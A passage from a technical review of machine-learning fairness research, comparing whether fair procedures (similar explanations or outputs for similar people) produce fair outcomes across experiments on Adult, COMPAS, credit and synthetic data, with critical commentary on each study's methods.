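This kind of resampling creates the bias that the penalty is designed to remove. Suppose that in both groups, 10 out of every 100 people with a certain income and job have a positive outcome. If a researcher duplicates every positive case in the advantaged group, that group now has 20 positive cases out of 110, or 18%, while the other group still has 10%. A network trained on these records will learn to predict a rate about 8 percentage points higher for people in the advantaged group than for otherwise identical people in the other group. The duplicates also give the advantaged group more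 people whose features are associated with a positive outcome, so some of the new gap is in the composition component. But much of it is unequal treatment that a matched-pair method can find.

Without the resampled data, the evidence is weaker. Adult, COMPAS and LSAT are the only real data sets that Wang and colleagues left unchanged. The average gap across Adult and COMPAS was 21.0 points before the penalty and 20.8 after, so nearly all the improvement across the three came from LSAT. The reason for that improvement is unclear.

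The resampled results still have some value. Some real prejudice probably takes a similar form, such as the fixed penalty on immigrants' salaries in Žliobaitė's example, and the results indicate that the method can find and remove it. They can't show how common such prejudice is in real records.

### Fair and unfair data, fair and unfair procedures

Wang and colleagues trained networks on both fair and biased data, using fair and unfair procedures with each, to separate the effect of the data from that of the procedure. The biased data were the seven sets above. To make fair versions of the real data, they used learning fair representations, a technique that rewrites people's features so that they no longer carry information about the protected attribute. For the synthetic data, they generated groups with equal rates of positive outcomes.

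Wang and colleagues used the training penalty to produce fair procedures. To produce unfair ones, they gave the penalty a negative weight, which rewarded the network for giving matched people different reasons. This didn't work on the rewritten real data, because the networks had no group information to discriminate with. The researchers therefore added either the true attribute or a fake one that assigned each person to a group at random with equal probability. The table shows the demographic parity gaps, in percentage points, for the version with the fake attribute, where the data favour neither group.

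| Data set | Fair data, fair procedure | Biased data, fair procedure | Fair data, unfair procedure | Biased data, unfair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8 | 5.5 | 37.5 | 17.8 |
| Bank | 0.3 | 6.9 | 28.4 | 20.3 |
| COMPAS | 5.3 | 26.1 | 32.8 | 28.4 |
| Default | 0.7 | 5.8 | 46.6 | 14.6 |
| KDD | 0.6 | 2.6 | 20.6 | 17.0 |
| LSAT | 0.2 | 0.4 | 43.8 | 25.5 |
| Synthetic | 1.2 | 22.2 | 12.4 | 34.2 |
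| Mean | 1.4 | 9.9 | 31.7 | 22.5 |

When both the data and the procedure were fair, the gaps almost disappeared. This follows mathematically, because the rewriting removes the groups' differences in features and the penalty removes most of the difference in treatment. The results for biased data and a fair procedure are more informative, with small gaps on some data sets and gaps of more than 20 points on COMPAS and the synthetic data. When Wang and colleagues gradually varied the bias in the synthetic data while keeping the procedure fair, the gap in the network's decisions rose steadily with the bias.

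Wang and colleagues conclude that biased data and unfair procedures both cause unfair outcomes, and that the procedure matters more. The first part is well supported, but the second depends on how unfair they chose to make the procedure. They set the negative weight at −0.10 for the coin-toss data, −0.40 for the fair synthetic data and −0.02 for the biased data. A more negative weight would presumably have produced a more unfair network and a larger gap. The different weights are probably also why an unfair procedure produced a larger average gap on fair data than on biased data. On the synthetic data, the only set where they knew how the outcomes arose, biased data alone produced a larger gap (22.2 points) than an unfair procedure alone (12.4).

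Ordinary networks, trained only for accuracy, are a better guide to how unfair a procedure is likely to be when nobody intends it to be unfair. Their average gap on the biased data was 19.1 points. It fell to 9.9 with a fair procedure and to 1.4 when the data were fair as well. By this rough estimate, the procedure accounts for about 9 points of the gap and the data for about 8.5.

That comparison also depends on the settings. Wang and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.5 for most of the biased data sets, but raised it to 3.0 for Adult and 2.0 for LSAT because the networks' GPF scores there had been lower. The Adult gap then fell from 15.4 points to 5.5, and the LSAT gap from 6.3 to 0.4. They don't report accuracy at these stronger settings, so readers can't tell whether the networks narrowed the gaps by giving nearly everyone the same prediction. At the original setting, for which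 they do report accuracy, the average gap with a fair procedure was 12.2 points. By that measure, the procedure accounts for about 7 points and the data for about 11, so the data contributes more than the procedure, the reverse of the earlier result.

The significance tests add little, because even small differences were significant. Wang and colleagues found that biased data produced a significantly larger gap than fair data on all seven datasets when the procedure was fair, but on LSAT the two gaps were only 0.4 and 0.2 points.

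### When a neutral procedure widens the gap

The same paper contains the experiment that best shows how a fairer procedure can make outcomes less fair. Wang and colleagues trained a simple logistic regression model on the protected attribute and the features that were only weakly correlated with it. They set the weight on the attribute by hand, trying 100 values on each data set. A positive weight favours the advantaged group, a negative one favours the disadvantaged group, and zero is neutral.

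Suppose a bank lends to applicants who score 60 or above. Group A's scores are spread evenly from 40 to 80 and group B's from 30 to 70, so the bank approves half of group A and a quarter of group B. The table shows what happens if the bank raises or lowers every score in group A.

| Points added to group A | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
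| −10 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| −20 | 0% | 25% | 25, favouring B |

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. When the attribute had a weight of zero, the GPF score was at or near 1, but a gap remained. As the weight rose above zero, the score fell and the gap grew. As the weight dropped below zero, the score also fell, but the gap narrowed at first, then widened once the bias in the procedure outweighed the bias in the data. The gap was therefore smallest at a weight that favoured the disadvantaged group. They repeated this on the synthetic data with 2,500 combinations of data bias and attribute weight, and found that the two biases added up when they favoured the same group and offset each other when they favoured different groups.

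Making the procedure neutral can therefore open a gap, as in the earlier loan example where the model favoured group B. Here, when a bank stops deducting 10 points from group A, the gap grows from zero to 25 points.

Models that favour the disadvantaged group are likely to exist, because common fairness tools produce them. Wang and colleagues trained networks to have a smaller demographic parity gap, using three established methods: a penalty, a constraint and adversarial training. All three cut the gap considerably, but the GPF scores stayed close to 0. On COMPAS and LSAT, where the ordinary networks had reasoned about both groups in a similar way, the scores dropped. According to the SHAP values, the networks had begun to favour the disadvantaged group, which offset the other group's advantage in the data. If a bank had trained its lending model this way and an auditor then required it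 to treat matched applicants alike, the approval gap would probably widen again.

Wang and colleagues prefer to remove the bias from the data before training a fair procedure, so that neither has to offset the other. This is appealing when the difference between the groups in the data comes from an error, such as one-sided record-keeping. If the difference is real, in income for example, rewriting the data hides information about who can repay and so changes how the bank treats people. The favouritism has then moved from the model to the data preparation, which the GPF score doesn't measure.

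The paper reports similar results for equalized odds and for the gap among people with a positive true outcome, but doesn't give the figures.

### Fair in process, unfair in outcome

The 2026 paper contains direct examples of models that pass the test of procedure and fail a test of outcomes. The fair models in it are the ones that Wang and colleagues built from features with little correlation with the protected attribute. Using their convention that a gap of 10 points or more is unfair, three of the nine failed on at least one measure of outcomes:

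- On Dutch, a set of census records, the model's GPF score was 1.000 and its demographic parity gap was 14.0 points, although its equalized odds gap was only 5.1.
- On COMPAS the score was also 1.000. The demographic parity gap was 18.2 points and the equalized odds gap 14.9.
- On synthetic data, again with a score of 1.000, the demographic parity gap was only 1.5 points but the equalized odds gap was 11.9.

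Ordinary networks on COMPAS and LSAT also passed the procedural test, with scores of 0.619 and 0.422, but their demographic parity gaps were above 20 points. Conversely, the ordinary network on Adult failed the procedural test with a score of 0.012, but its equalized odds gap was 8.9 points, which counts as fair.

The fair models still had smaller gaps than the networks trained on all the features, whose gap on Dutch was 35.5 points. But it is hard to attribute this to the fairer procedure alone, because Wang and colleagues built the fair models by dropping every feature whose correlation with the protected attribute was at least 0.10 (0.20 for COMPAS and LSAT). This removes the attribute and its proxies, but also legitimate features that differ between the groups, and so part of the composition component. On COMPAS, where the training penalty had left the gap slightly wider, the model with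 only three features had a gap of 18.2 points, against 23.9 for the ordinary network.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more targeted repair. They tested each feature's SHAP values separately and flagged a feature as unfair if matched people from the two groups had significantly different values. This flagged an average of 2.8 features per run on Adult and only sex on Default. When they retrained the networks without the flagged features, GPF scores rose sharply and outcome gaps narrowed considerably, many to below 10 points. Average accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.5%, with the largest loss, 2 points, on the synthetic data.

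However, the researchers had designed most of the starting models to be unfair. They had resampled four of the nine data sets, and on COMPAS and LSAT they had trained the networks to have a larger demographic parity gap, because ordinary training didn't produce a clear enough bias. Only the Adult and Dutch models had ordinary training on real data. On those two data sets, retraining without the flagged features lowered accuracy by 0.2 and 1.7 points.

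The other repair keeps the existing network and trains it further, with a penalty on the size of the gradients for the flagged features. The penalty applies even to a constant bonus for men, as long as the test has flagged sex, because it acts on the gradients themselves instead of the differences between matched people. This repair reduced accuracy more than the first, by 1.8 points on average, 3 on Dutch and 5.5 on the synthetic data. Wang and colleagues adapted it from the method that Dimanov and colleagues had used to hide a model's unfairness, extending it from the protected attribute to all the flagged features. Models altered by the original method still had unfair outcomes, even though the protected attribute appeared to contribute almost nothing. The rise in GPF scores after this repair is therefore weak evidence that the networks had changed how they decided. The outcome gaps also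 narrowed somewhat, which is harder to fake.

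## Experiments in which fair reasoning and fair outcomes came apart

In most of Wang and colleagues' networks, giving similar people similar reasons narrowed the gap in outcomes between groups. Other teams have tested the link between fair procedures and fair outcomes using different measures of a fair procedure. An early experiment found a strong link, but several later ones found a weak link or none.

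### Dropping the features that people consider unfair

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues scored a model's process by the share of people who accepted every feature it used. To compare this score with outcomes, they trained a logistic regression on every subset of nine features in the COMPAS data (2⁹ = 512 models) and every subset of 16 features in data on New York police stops (65,536 models), where the task was to predict whether the person stopped had an illegal weapon. They measured how unfair each model's outcomes were by adding the difference between white and non-white people's false positive rates to the difference between their false negative rates.

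Every model with high process fairness had similar error rates for both groups, while the gap in error rates varied widely among models with low process fairness. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that the features most people accepted, such as the current charge, happened to carry little information about race. They warn that a fair process may not produce fair outcomes where accepted features do correlate with race.

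The way the researchers score a process probably contributed too. Adding a feature can only lower the score, so the models with the best scores tend to use few features. When they required a perfect score, only the empty feature set qualified. A model with no inputs makes the same prediction for everyone, so it has no gap, and a model with one or two weak inputs comes close to that.

Fairer feature sets were less accurate, with accuracy ranging from about 54% to 68% on COMPAS. Adding the number of prior offences gave the first large gain in accuracy. Adding age gave the next, but 55% of people thought the resulting feature set was unfair. The fairness score also depends on who answers the survey. Very conservative respondents rated the features as fairer than very liberal respondents did, and liberals lowered their ratings more when a feature increased disparity.

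### Explaining each person twice

Later experiments compared the model's reasons instead of its list of inputs. Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*, propose a measure that needs no matching between real people:

1. Copy each person's record and change only the protected attribute.
2. Calculate a list of SHAP values for the original and for the copy.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two lists for each feature.
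4. Average the differences over everyone and add them up across features.

If a model gives men 5 extra points, as in the earlier example, sex contributes +2.5 to a man's score and −2.5 to his female copy's, so the Explanation Difference is 5. A penalty on this difference would apply to the constant bonus, which a comparison of gradients can miss.

But the measure can't detect proxies. If a bank deletes sex from the inputs, the model receives identical inputs for the original and the copy, so the score is 0 no matter how well the remaining features predict sex. The salary model that recovered part of the penalty on immigrants through their education would also score 0.

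Germino and colleagues tested the measure on nine public data sets, including Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and records of students' course results. They trained networks on every combination of three goals: predictive performance (the F1 score), a small demographic parity gap and a small Explanation Difference. They ranked eight networks on each data set over ten random splits. The table shows the average ranks of six of them, where 1 is best and 8 worst.

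| What the network trained for | F1 | Demographic parity | Explanation Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 only | 2.07 | 6.67 | 7.28 |
| F1 and parity | 2.53 | 5.33 | 6.11 |
| F1 and explanations | 3.50 | 5.65 | 5.32 |
| All three | 4.17 | 4.30 | 4.62 |
| Parity only | 6.11 | 2.64 | 2.23 |
| Explanations only | 6.80 | 4.22 | 3.82 |

Adding the explanation goal to F1 improved the average rank on parity modestly, from 6.67 to 5.65, but adding the parity goal itself improved it only to 5.33. Both effects are hard to judge because ranks give the order of the networks, not the size of the gaps. A rank of 5.65 could mean a gap one point smaller or ten points smaller. The networks that ignored F1 also took many of the best ranks on fairness, which left the remaining ranks for the useful networks.

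The network trained only for explanations had fairer outcomes than any network trained on F1 plus one other goal, but it predicted poorly because its objective didn't reward correct predictions. A network that gives everyone the same score has no contributions to compare, so its Explanation Difference and parity gap are both 0. In this case a fair procedure does bring fair outcomes, but, as with refusing every applicant, only because everyone gets the same result.

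Germino and colleagues also scored the networks on GPF, the matched-pair measure from Wang and colleagues. Adding the explanation goal to F1 made the average rank on GPF slightly worse, from 4.21 to 4.66. GPF and the explanation goal are both supposed to capture whether a model gives similar people similar reasons, but a network can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

### One person compared with two averages

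Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, also explain each person twice, but they keep the person the same and change the point of comparison. They use integrated gradients, an attribution method that starts from a reference person b and moves in a straight line to the actual person x. The contribution of feature j is

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × (average slope of the score in feature j along the line),

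and the contributions add up to the difference between the two people's scores. One reference is the average man with the same true outcome as the person, and the other is the average woman with that outcome. Popoola and Sheppard rescale both lists of contributions to the same length, so that only the proportions matter, and penalise the distance between them during training.

Suppose a loan score adds 0.8 points for each thousand of income and subtracts 1 point for each thousand of debt. A woman who repaid her loan earns 60 thousand and owes 15 thousand. The average man who repaid earns 55 thousand and owes 10 thousand, and the average woman who repaid earns 50 thousand and owes 12 thousand.

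| Compared with | Income contributes | Debt contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Average man who repaid | +4 | −5 |
| Average woman who repaid | +8 | −3 |

The same woman gets two quite different explanations from a model that applies one rule to everyone and never sees her sex. In such a model, the difference comes entirely from the group averages. The measure therefore reflects both unequal treatment and differences in the groups' circumstances, and a network can improve its score by relying less on any feature whose average differs between groups.

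Popoola and Sheppard themselves raise a similar objection in their later paper on credit, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*. They imagine two applicants who earn 60 and 62 thousand, in groups that average 50 and 55 thousand. The applicants earn 10 and 7 thousand more than their group averages, so when each is compared with their own group, income appears to count for less for the second applicant even if the model weighs it identically. Using the same reference for both applicants removes this effect.

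The earlier paper trained networks with penalties on both the explanation distance and the equalized odds gap, and compared them with ordinary networks on four data sets. It adds the two differences in error rates instead of averaging them, so its equalized odds gaps are twice as large as they would be under the definition above. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Data set | Explanation distance | Equalized odds gap | F1 |
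|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 33.3 → 12.0 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 2.3 → 2.3 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 14.2 → 14.1 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
| Bank | 0.169 → 0.057 | 7.6 → 6.2 | 0.538 → 0.534 |

The explanation distance fell by about two-thirds or more on every data set. The outcome gap shrank substantially only on German Credit, the smallest data set, where it also varied a lot between runs. The penalty on outcomes could account for that improvement. On Adult, the networks' explanations for people became nearly the same against either average, but the difference in error rates did not change, even with a penalty applied directly to it.

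### How closely the two measures move together

Popoola and Sheppard then pooled 140 trained models (seven methods, four data sets and five splits of each) and checked whether those with a smaller explanation distance also had a smaller equalized odds gap. The correlation was r = 0.244, so a linear fit on one measure explained 5.9% of the variation in the other.

| Data set | Correlation | p-value |
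|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.383 | 0.02 |
| Bank | 0.263 | 0.13 |
| Adult | −0.018 | 0.92 |
| COMPAS | −0.117 | 0.50 |

They conclude that the two kinds of fairness are partly distinct and that the link between them depends on the data. The first conclusion seems right, but the results for each data set are weak evidence for the second. Each data set contributes only 35 models, so a correlation must reach about 0.33 to be significant, and the correlation on Bank could be as real as the one on German Credit. The models are also not independent, since all seven methods used the same five splits.

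On COMPAS, five of the seven methods, including the ordinary network, had the same F1 score and the same equalized odds gap to three decimal places, so there was almost no variation to correlate. Adult is therefore the only data set where a link between fair reasoning and fair outcomes had a reasonable chance to appear and didn't.

The COMPAS scores are also implausibly high. When roughly half the people in the data reoffend, an F1 of 0.967 means that about 97% of predictions are right. The best models of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues and the networks that Wang and colleagues trained were right about 68% of the time. The most likely explanation is that one of the inputs reveals whether the person reoffended, as a column that officials filled in after a new arrest would. Popoola and Sheppard don't list their 18 inputs, so readers can't check. *GESD*, another of their papers, reports a similarly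 suspicious F1 of 0.98 on recidivism data.

A leak like this would undermine the test of outcomes. A model whose inputs reveal who will reoffend makes almost no errors, so its error rates can hardly differ between groups, whatever its procedure. Popoola and Sheppard ran their ablation, removing one penalty at a time, only on COMPAS. The equalized odds gap was 1.7 points and F1 was 0.974 with both penalties, with either one and with neither.

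They take this as a sign that a model can reason more consistently without worse outcomes. The result would fit a network whose predictions barely changed just as well. The ordinary network's explanation distance was 0.030 in this ablation but 0.193 in the main comparison, a difference far larger than any effect of the penalties in the ablation. The ablation therefore provides very little evidence about whether fairer reasoning narrows gaps.

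### Credit models that decide alike and reason differently

In their credit paper, Popoola and Sheppard again use real pairs of people, matching each applicant with the member of the other group who has the same true outcome and the most similar financial features. These features exclude anything that might stand in for group membership, such as a postcode. They explain the model's decision for each applicant relative to the same average, rescale the two lists of reasons to equal length, and score the distance between them from 0 for identical reasons to 1 for opposite reasons. They then sort the pairs into four classes, according to whether the decisions agree and whether the reasons agree. They call the class with the same decision but different reasons "hidden bias".

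On German Credit, three established methods for making outcomes fairer put about 90% of applicants in that class, compared with 68% for an ordinary network and 17% for a network with penalties on both explanations and outcomes. On American mortgage applications from 2024, the ordinary network and every outcome method put about half the applicants in the class, while the network with both penalties put 1% there.

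In the German data, the three methods equalised the decisions within each matched pair, but their outcomes were still unfair. Their equalized odds gaps (here the larger of the two differences in error rates) were 18, 21 and 34 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary network. These results therefore don't show that fair outcomes can hide unfair reasoning.

The Adult data provide a clearer case. One of the three methods, the reductions approach, repeatedly retrains a classifier, adjusting the penalty for each kind of error until the groups' error rates are close. It improved outcomes, cutting the equalized odds gap from 12.4 points to 4.8 and the demographic parity gap from 18.0 to 11.2. But reasoning got worse by this measure, with the average difference in reasons rising from 0.48 to 0.60 and the share of people in the "hidden bias" class rising from 68% to 93%.

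How much worse is uncertain, because the measure can indicate unfairness where there is none. Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, at 0.8 points per thousand, and the average income is 50 thousand. One applicant earns 51 thousand and her match earns 49. Income contributes +0.8 to her score and −0.8 to his. Rescaling turns these into +1 and −1, the largest possible difference, although the model applied the same rule to two nearly identical people. With many features the effect is less extreme, but it doesn't disappear.

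Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that imperfect matches leave some difference even when a model is fair to both groups. Their synthetic data suggest that the effect is large. They made the outcome depend only on financial features, which had the same distribution in both groups, so an accurate network had little reason to treat the groups differently. The ordinary network was very accurate, yet the measure put 39% of people in the "hidden bias" class, and the penalties reduced that share only to 30%.

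If the mortgage results are reliable, they again show a model's reasons changing while the fairness of its outcomes barely changed. The two penalties cut the average difference in reasons from 0.36 to 0.16, but the equalized odds gap was under 1 point with or without them. Here too the ordinary network looks implausibly good, scoring a random approved applicant above a random refused one 99.8% of the time. Lenders' decisions are seldom that predictable from an applicant's finances, so one of the inputs may again reveal the decision.

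Popoola and Sheppard suggest that procedural fairness may be the more fundamental goal, with fair procedures leading to fair outcomes but not the reverse. Their evidence that fair procedures lead to fair outcomes is the German Credit network whose equalized odds gap closed under the explanation penalty alone. That gap may have closed because the network approved everyone, and they also report that strong explanation penalties pushed networks toward giving nearly everyone the same prediction.

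The other half of the claim rests on the penalty on outcomes, which left the share in the "hidden bias" class almost unchanged, at 71% against 70%. But outcomes became less fair under that penalty, with the equalized odds gap rising from 26 points to 35, so the experiment can't show what happens to reasoning when outcomes become fairer.

### Training for fair outcomes and checking the reasons

Three teams have tested whether making outcomes fairer also makes reasoning fairer, and their results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained for equal outcomes came to favour the disadvantaged group, so their reasoning did not become even-handed. Yang and Howe found that penalising unequal outcomes tended to bring the groups' explanations closer together, and that adding a penalty on explanations brought further improvement.

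Germino and colleagues conclude that fair outcomes and fair reasoning need separate training goals, but their results are more mixed. Adding the parity goal to F1 improved the average rank on Explanation Difference from 7.28 to 6.11. They also compared five established methods for fair outcomes with an ordinary network, whose average rank on Explanation Difference was 6.05 among nine methods. Three of the five ranked better than the ordinary network and two ranked worse. One of those two, adversarial training, also barely improved outcomes. The other, the reductions approach, again made outcomes much fairer and explanations less alike.

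In a single run on the law school data, adversarial training produced a network with a demographic parity gap of only 0.03 points but an Explanation Difference of 0.43, the worst of any method. Being male counted against applicants, which offset men's advantage on other features. A network trained for all three goals had a parity gap of 0.27 points and an Explanation Difference of 0.03.

Much of the apparent clash may come from differences in what each team measured. Yang and Howe compare the average attributions of whole groups, Germino and colleagues compare a person with a copy, and Wang and colleagues compare matched people. In the earlier model that scores applicants on income alone, men average 8 points more than women because they earn more. Engineers could narrow that gap by making the model rely less on income, or by keeping its use of income the same and giving women 8 extra points.

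| Model | Gap in average scores | Difference in groups' average contributions, summed over features | Difference in contributions within a matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at 0.8 points per thousand | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Income at 0.4 points per thousand | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Income at 0.8, plus 8 points for women | 0 | 16 | 8 |

Relying less on income improves the average measure but doesn't change the matched-pair measure, which was already perfect. Giving women extra points worsens both measures. Two teams could therefore train the same network and disagree about whether fairer outcomes align explanations, with the team that measures averages finding that they do and the team that measures matched pairs finding no such effect.

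The gap in average scores is the sum of the features' differences in average explanations, so the average measure is always large when the outcome gap is large. The matched-pair measure, however, can be zero whatever the gap. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* uses the sum to trace a gap to particular inputs.

The effect also depends on the original model. If that model gave men 5 extra points, training for equal outcomes would first remove those points, which would improve the matched-pair measure. It would worsen the measure only once the model started giving women extra points. A mild penalty could therefore make the reasons applied to men and women more alike, even if a strong penalty made them less alike. This might explain why a parity goal helped a little in one of Germino and colleagues' experiments while the reductions approach did harm in another, though they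 did not test this explanation.

Other researchers measure whether a model's explanations are equally good for both groups. In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard change each person's features slightly, record how much the explanation shifts, and compare the average stability of the two groups. Of four methods tested on one set of school records, adversarial training gave the smallest demographic parity gap (3 points) but the largest difference in stability. On another set, the method with the smallest parity gap also had one of the smallest differences in stability. A model could give both groups equally stable explanations while favouring one of them in its decisions, so there is little reason to expect this kind of procedural fairness to track fair outcomes.

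Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, nevertheless report that closing the gap in explanation quality between groups also reduced bias in predictions. They measure quality by how much the model's performance drops when the feature the explanation ranks as most important is hidden. Their training penalty pushes the network to represent people from different groups similarly if they have the same true outcome, both with all features visible and with the top feature hidden. The part applied with all features visible is the same penalty they had designed to make outcomes fairer. Some improvement in outcomes was therefore built into the method, so the result can't show that better explanations caused it.

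## Experiments that train for similar outputs for similar people

Engineers can also train a model directly to give similar people similar outputs, without using its explanations, which makes Dwork and colleagues' condition a training goal. This requires a metric for how similar two people are. Several teams tried this kind of training between 2018 and 2022, and its effect on gaps between groups depended largely on where they got the metric. Some learned it partly from people's sex and race, while others built it without that information.

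### Training against the worst comparable record

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, started from a familiar kind of audit, in which researchers change the names on résumés and see whether the response changes. The auditor is searching for a change that shouldn't matter but does. Their method, SenSR, runs a search like this throughout training. On the Adult census records it had four steps:

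1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts people's sex from their other features. Its weights define a direction in the data, and moving a record along this direction makes it look more typical of one sex.
2. Define a metric under which movement along this direction counts as no distance, and neither does a change to the sex or race column. Movement in any other direction counts as usual.
3. For each person, search for a comparable record on which the model does as badly as possible, given that person's true outcome.
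4. Adjust the model to do better on these altered records, then repeat from step 3.

In step 3, the search maximises

loss(x, yᵢ) − λ × d(x, xᵢ)²,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the person's real record and outcome, x is the altered record, d is the metric and λ is a price on distance. The algorithm raises λ when the records move further than a set budget on average, and lowers it when they move less. Movement along the sensitive direction costs nothing.

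Suppose the men in a bank's data earn more than the women but are otherwise the same. The direction that predicts sex is then income alone. The model gives a good score to a woman who earns 60 thousand and repaid her loan. The search will find that the model gives her record a poor score if the income is changed to 20 thousand, and training will push the model to predict repayment there too. After enough rounds, the model will stop using income.

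SenSR is looser than Dwork and colleagues' condition in one way, because it limits the average increase in loss that its search for altered records can cause, not the difference in outputs between every pair of similar people. It also compares the output for each altered record with the person's true outcome, so it rewards accuracy as well as consistency.

### Results on the census records

The task was to predict whether each of about 45,000 people earned at least $50,000 a year. Only a quarter did, so Yurochkin and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of high earners the model classifies correctly and the share of other people it classifies correctly. They measure the gender gap as the root mean square of the differences between men and women in these two shares. If the differences are 20 and 10 points, the gap is √((400 + 100)/2), or about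 16 points.

They also measured two kinds of consistency. For spouse consistency, they made two copies of each person, one with the relationship "husband" and one with "wife", and counted how often the network classified both copies the same way. For sex and race consistency, they made four copies, one for each combination of sex and race.

The table compares average results over ten random splits of the data for SenSR, an ordinary network and two other methods. Projection removes the sensitive directions from each person's record before ordinary training. Adversarial debiasing adds a second network that learns to predict each person's group from the first network's output, and trains the first network to make that prediction difficult.

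| Network | Balanced accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap | Spouse consistency | Sex and race consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 17.9 | 8.9 | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Projection | 82.7% | 14.5 | 6.4 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 8.2 | 7.0 | 80.7% | 84.1% |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 6.8 | 5.5 | 93.4% | 98.4% |

SenSR cut the equalized odds gap between genders from roughly 17 points to 6 and had the smallest gaps of the four, although its training goal does not include any gap between groups. Its balanced accuracy fell by 4 points.

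Adversarial debiasing achieved most of SenSR's reduction in the gender gap and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so a bank that cared only about error rates might prefer it. But it made the network less consistent. Switching "husband" to "wife" changed the classification for 19% of people, compared with 15% for the ordinary network and 7% for SenSR. This is probably because a network can offset men's advantage by reacting to features that reveal sex, as Wang and colleagues found when they trained networks for equal outcomes.

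The spouse test is a little artificial, because it labels some never-married men as wives. Yurochkin and colleagues count the result as a sign that SenSR's fairness generalizes, since they had not declared "husband" and "wife" irrelevant. However, the regression in step 1 could use the relationship column, so SenSR's metric probably already discounted part of the difference between the two. It can't have discounted all of the difference, because projection used the same directions and barely improved the score.

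The results cover error rates only, and the demographic parity gap must have stayed larger. When two groups have the same error rates, the gap between their rates of positive predictions is

(difference in the groups' true rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In these data, 31% of men and 11% of women earned at least $50,000. SenSR correctly classified about 79% of high earners and about 79% of everyone else, so even if its error rates had been the same for men and women, its demographic parity gap would have been about 0.20 × (0.79 − 0.21), or 12 percentage points.

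### Why the gap narrowed

In *Black Loans Matter*, Weber, Botros and colleagues (2020), researchers at IBM and the bank Wells Fargo, acknowledge that individual fairness doesn't imply group fairness in general, but they expect it to here because they learned the metric from group labels. Dwork and colleagues' theorem limits an individually fair model's gap to at most the distance between the groups under the metric. A metric that ignores the direction separating the groups reduces this distance, so it rules out part of the composition component in advance.

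The effect is clearest in Yurochkin and colleagues' other experiment. They trained a network to judge whether words are positive or negative, and it rated names typical of white Americans more favourably than names typical of black Americans. They then trained it with SenSR, using a list of New York baby names to learn which directions separate one name from another. The gap between the two sets of names fell from 7.01 to 0.30 on the network's scale, and the gap between male and female names from 5.59 to 0.19. Accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%. If the distance between any two names is zero, any two groups of names must get the same average score.

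Few people would object to that metric, because a name has no sentiment. The census metric is more contentious because the direction that distinguishes men from women may include occupation and hours worked, which are legitimate reasons for a difference in predicted income. Treating them as irrelevant is a judgment about fairness, and the smaller gap is partly a result of that judgment.

The metric can't explain all of SenSR's improvement on Adult. Projection makes a network completely insensitive to the same directions, but it cut the gender gap only from 17.9 to 14.5 points, so the rest of SenSR's improvement must have come from the training. SenSR also allows small movements in every other direction, which limits how strongly the network can react to any feature. This may have narrowed the gap and somewhat reduced accuracy, but Yurochkin and colleagues didn't test the two effects separately.

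Weber and colleagues describe a second way to learn a metric, called EXPLORE, which uses pairs of people. A pair counts as comparable if the two people have different races but the same true outcome, and as incomparable if their outcomes differ. EXPLORE finds the distance measure that best predicts which pairs are comparable. With this metric, SenSR did slightly better on Adult. The gender gap fell to 6.5 points and the race gap to 4.4, with balanced accuracy at 79.4% and spouse consistency at 96.6%.

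Using this metric comes close to assuming the result. If it worked perfectly, a black borrower and a white borrower who both repaid, or both defaulted, would always be at distance zero. An individually fair bank would have to give them the same chance of a loan. It would therefore approve the same share of black and white borrowers who would repay, and the same share of those who would default, which is equalized odds.

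Weber and colleagues still see a practical advantage for banks. Banks are mostly not allowed to collect customers' race, and they separate the staff who build models from the staff who check them. The checkers could learn the metric, using estimates of race where necessary, and pass only the metric to the builders. The builders could then train a fair model without seeing anyone's race. This would ease a difficulty with Žliobaitė's remedy for proxies, which requires the protected attribute during training.

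### A metric that leaves group out

A better test of whether fair treatment narrows gaps would use a metric that knows nothing about group. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, came close to this. Their method replaces each person's record with a blend of 10 to 30 typical records, which it learns from the data. It chooses them to minimise

λ × (difference between the old and new records) + μ × Σ (distance between two people's new records − their distance on unprotected features)².

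The second part of the formula penalises the method if it gives different new records to two people with the same qualifications but different sexes. An ordinary classifier then makes predictions from the new records. To measure consistency, Lahoti and colleagues compared each person's prediction with those of the ten people most similar to them on unprotected features.

The table shows the results of a classifier trained on the original data, then on the new records. The gaps are in percentage points. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

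| Data set | Groups | Consistency | Demographic parity gap | Gap in true positive rates | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 84% → 89% | 28 → 16 | 30 → 17 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Adult | Sex | 90% → 93% | 19 → 15 | 10 → 22 | 0.77 → 0.65 |
| German Credit | Age | 78% → 85% | 19 → 2 | 18 → 3 | 0.66 → 0.59 |

The demographic parity gap narrowed on all three data sets. The gap in true positive rates, which on Adult compares how often the model correctly identified men and women who earned over $50,000, narrowed on two data sets but more than doubled on Adult. The table shows the version of iFair that began with almost no weight on the protected attributes. Another version, with random starting weights, narrowed the true positive rate gap on Adult from 10 points to 7, so iFair doesn't always widen it.

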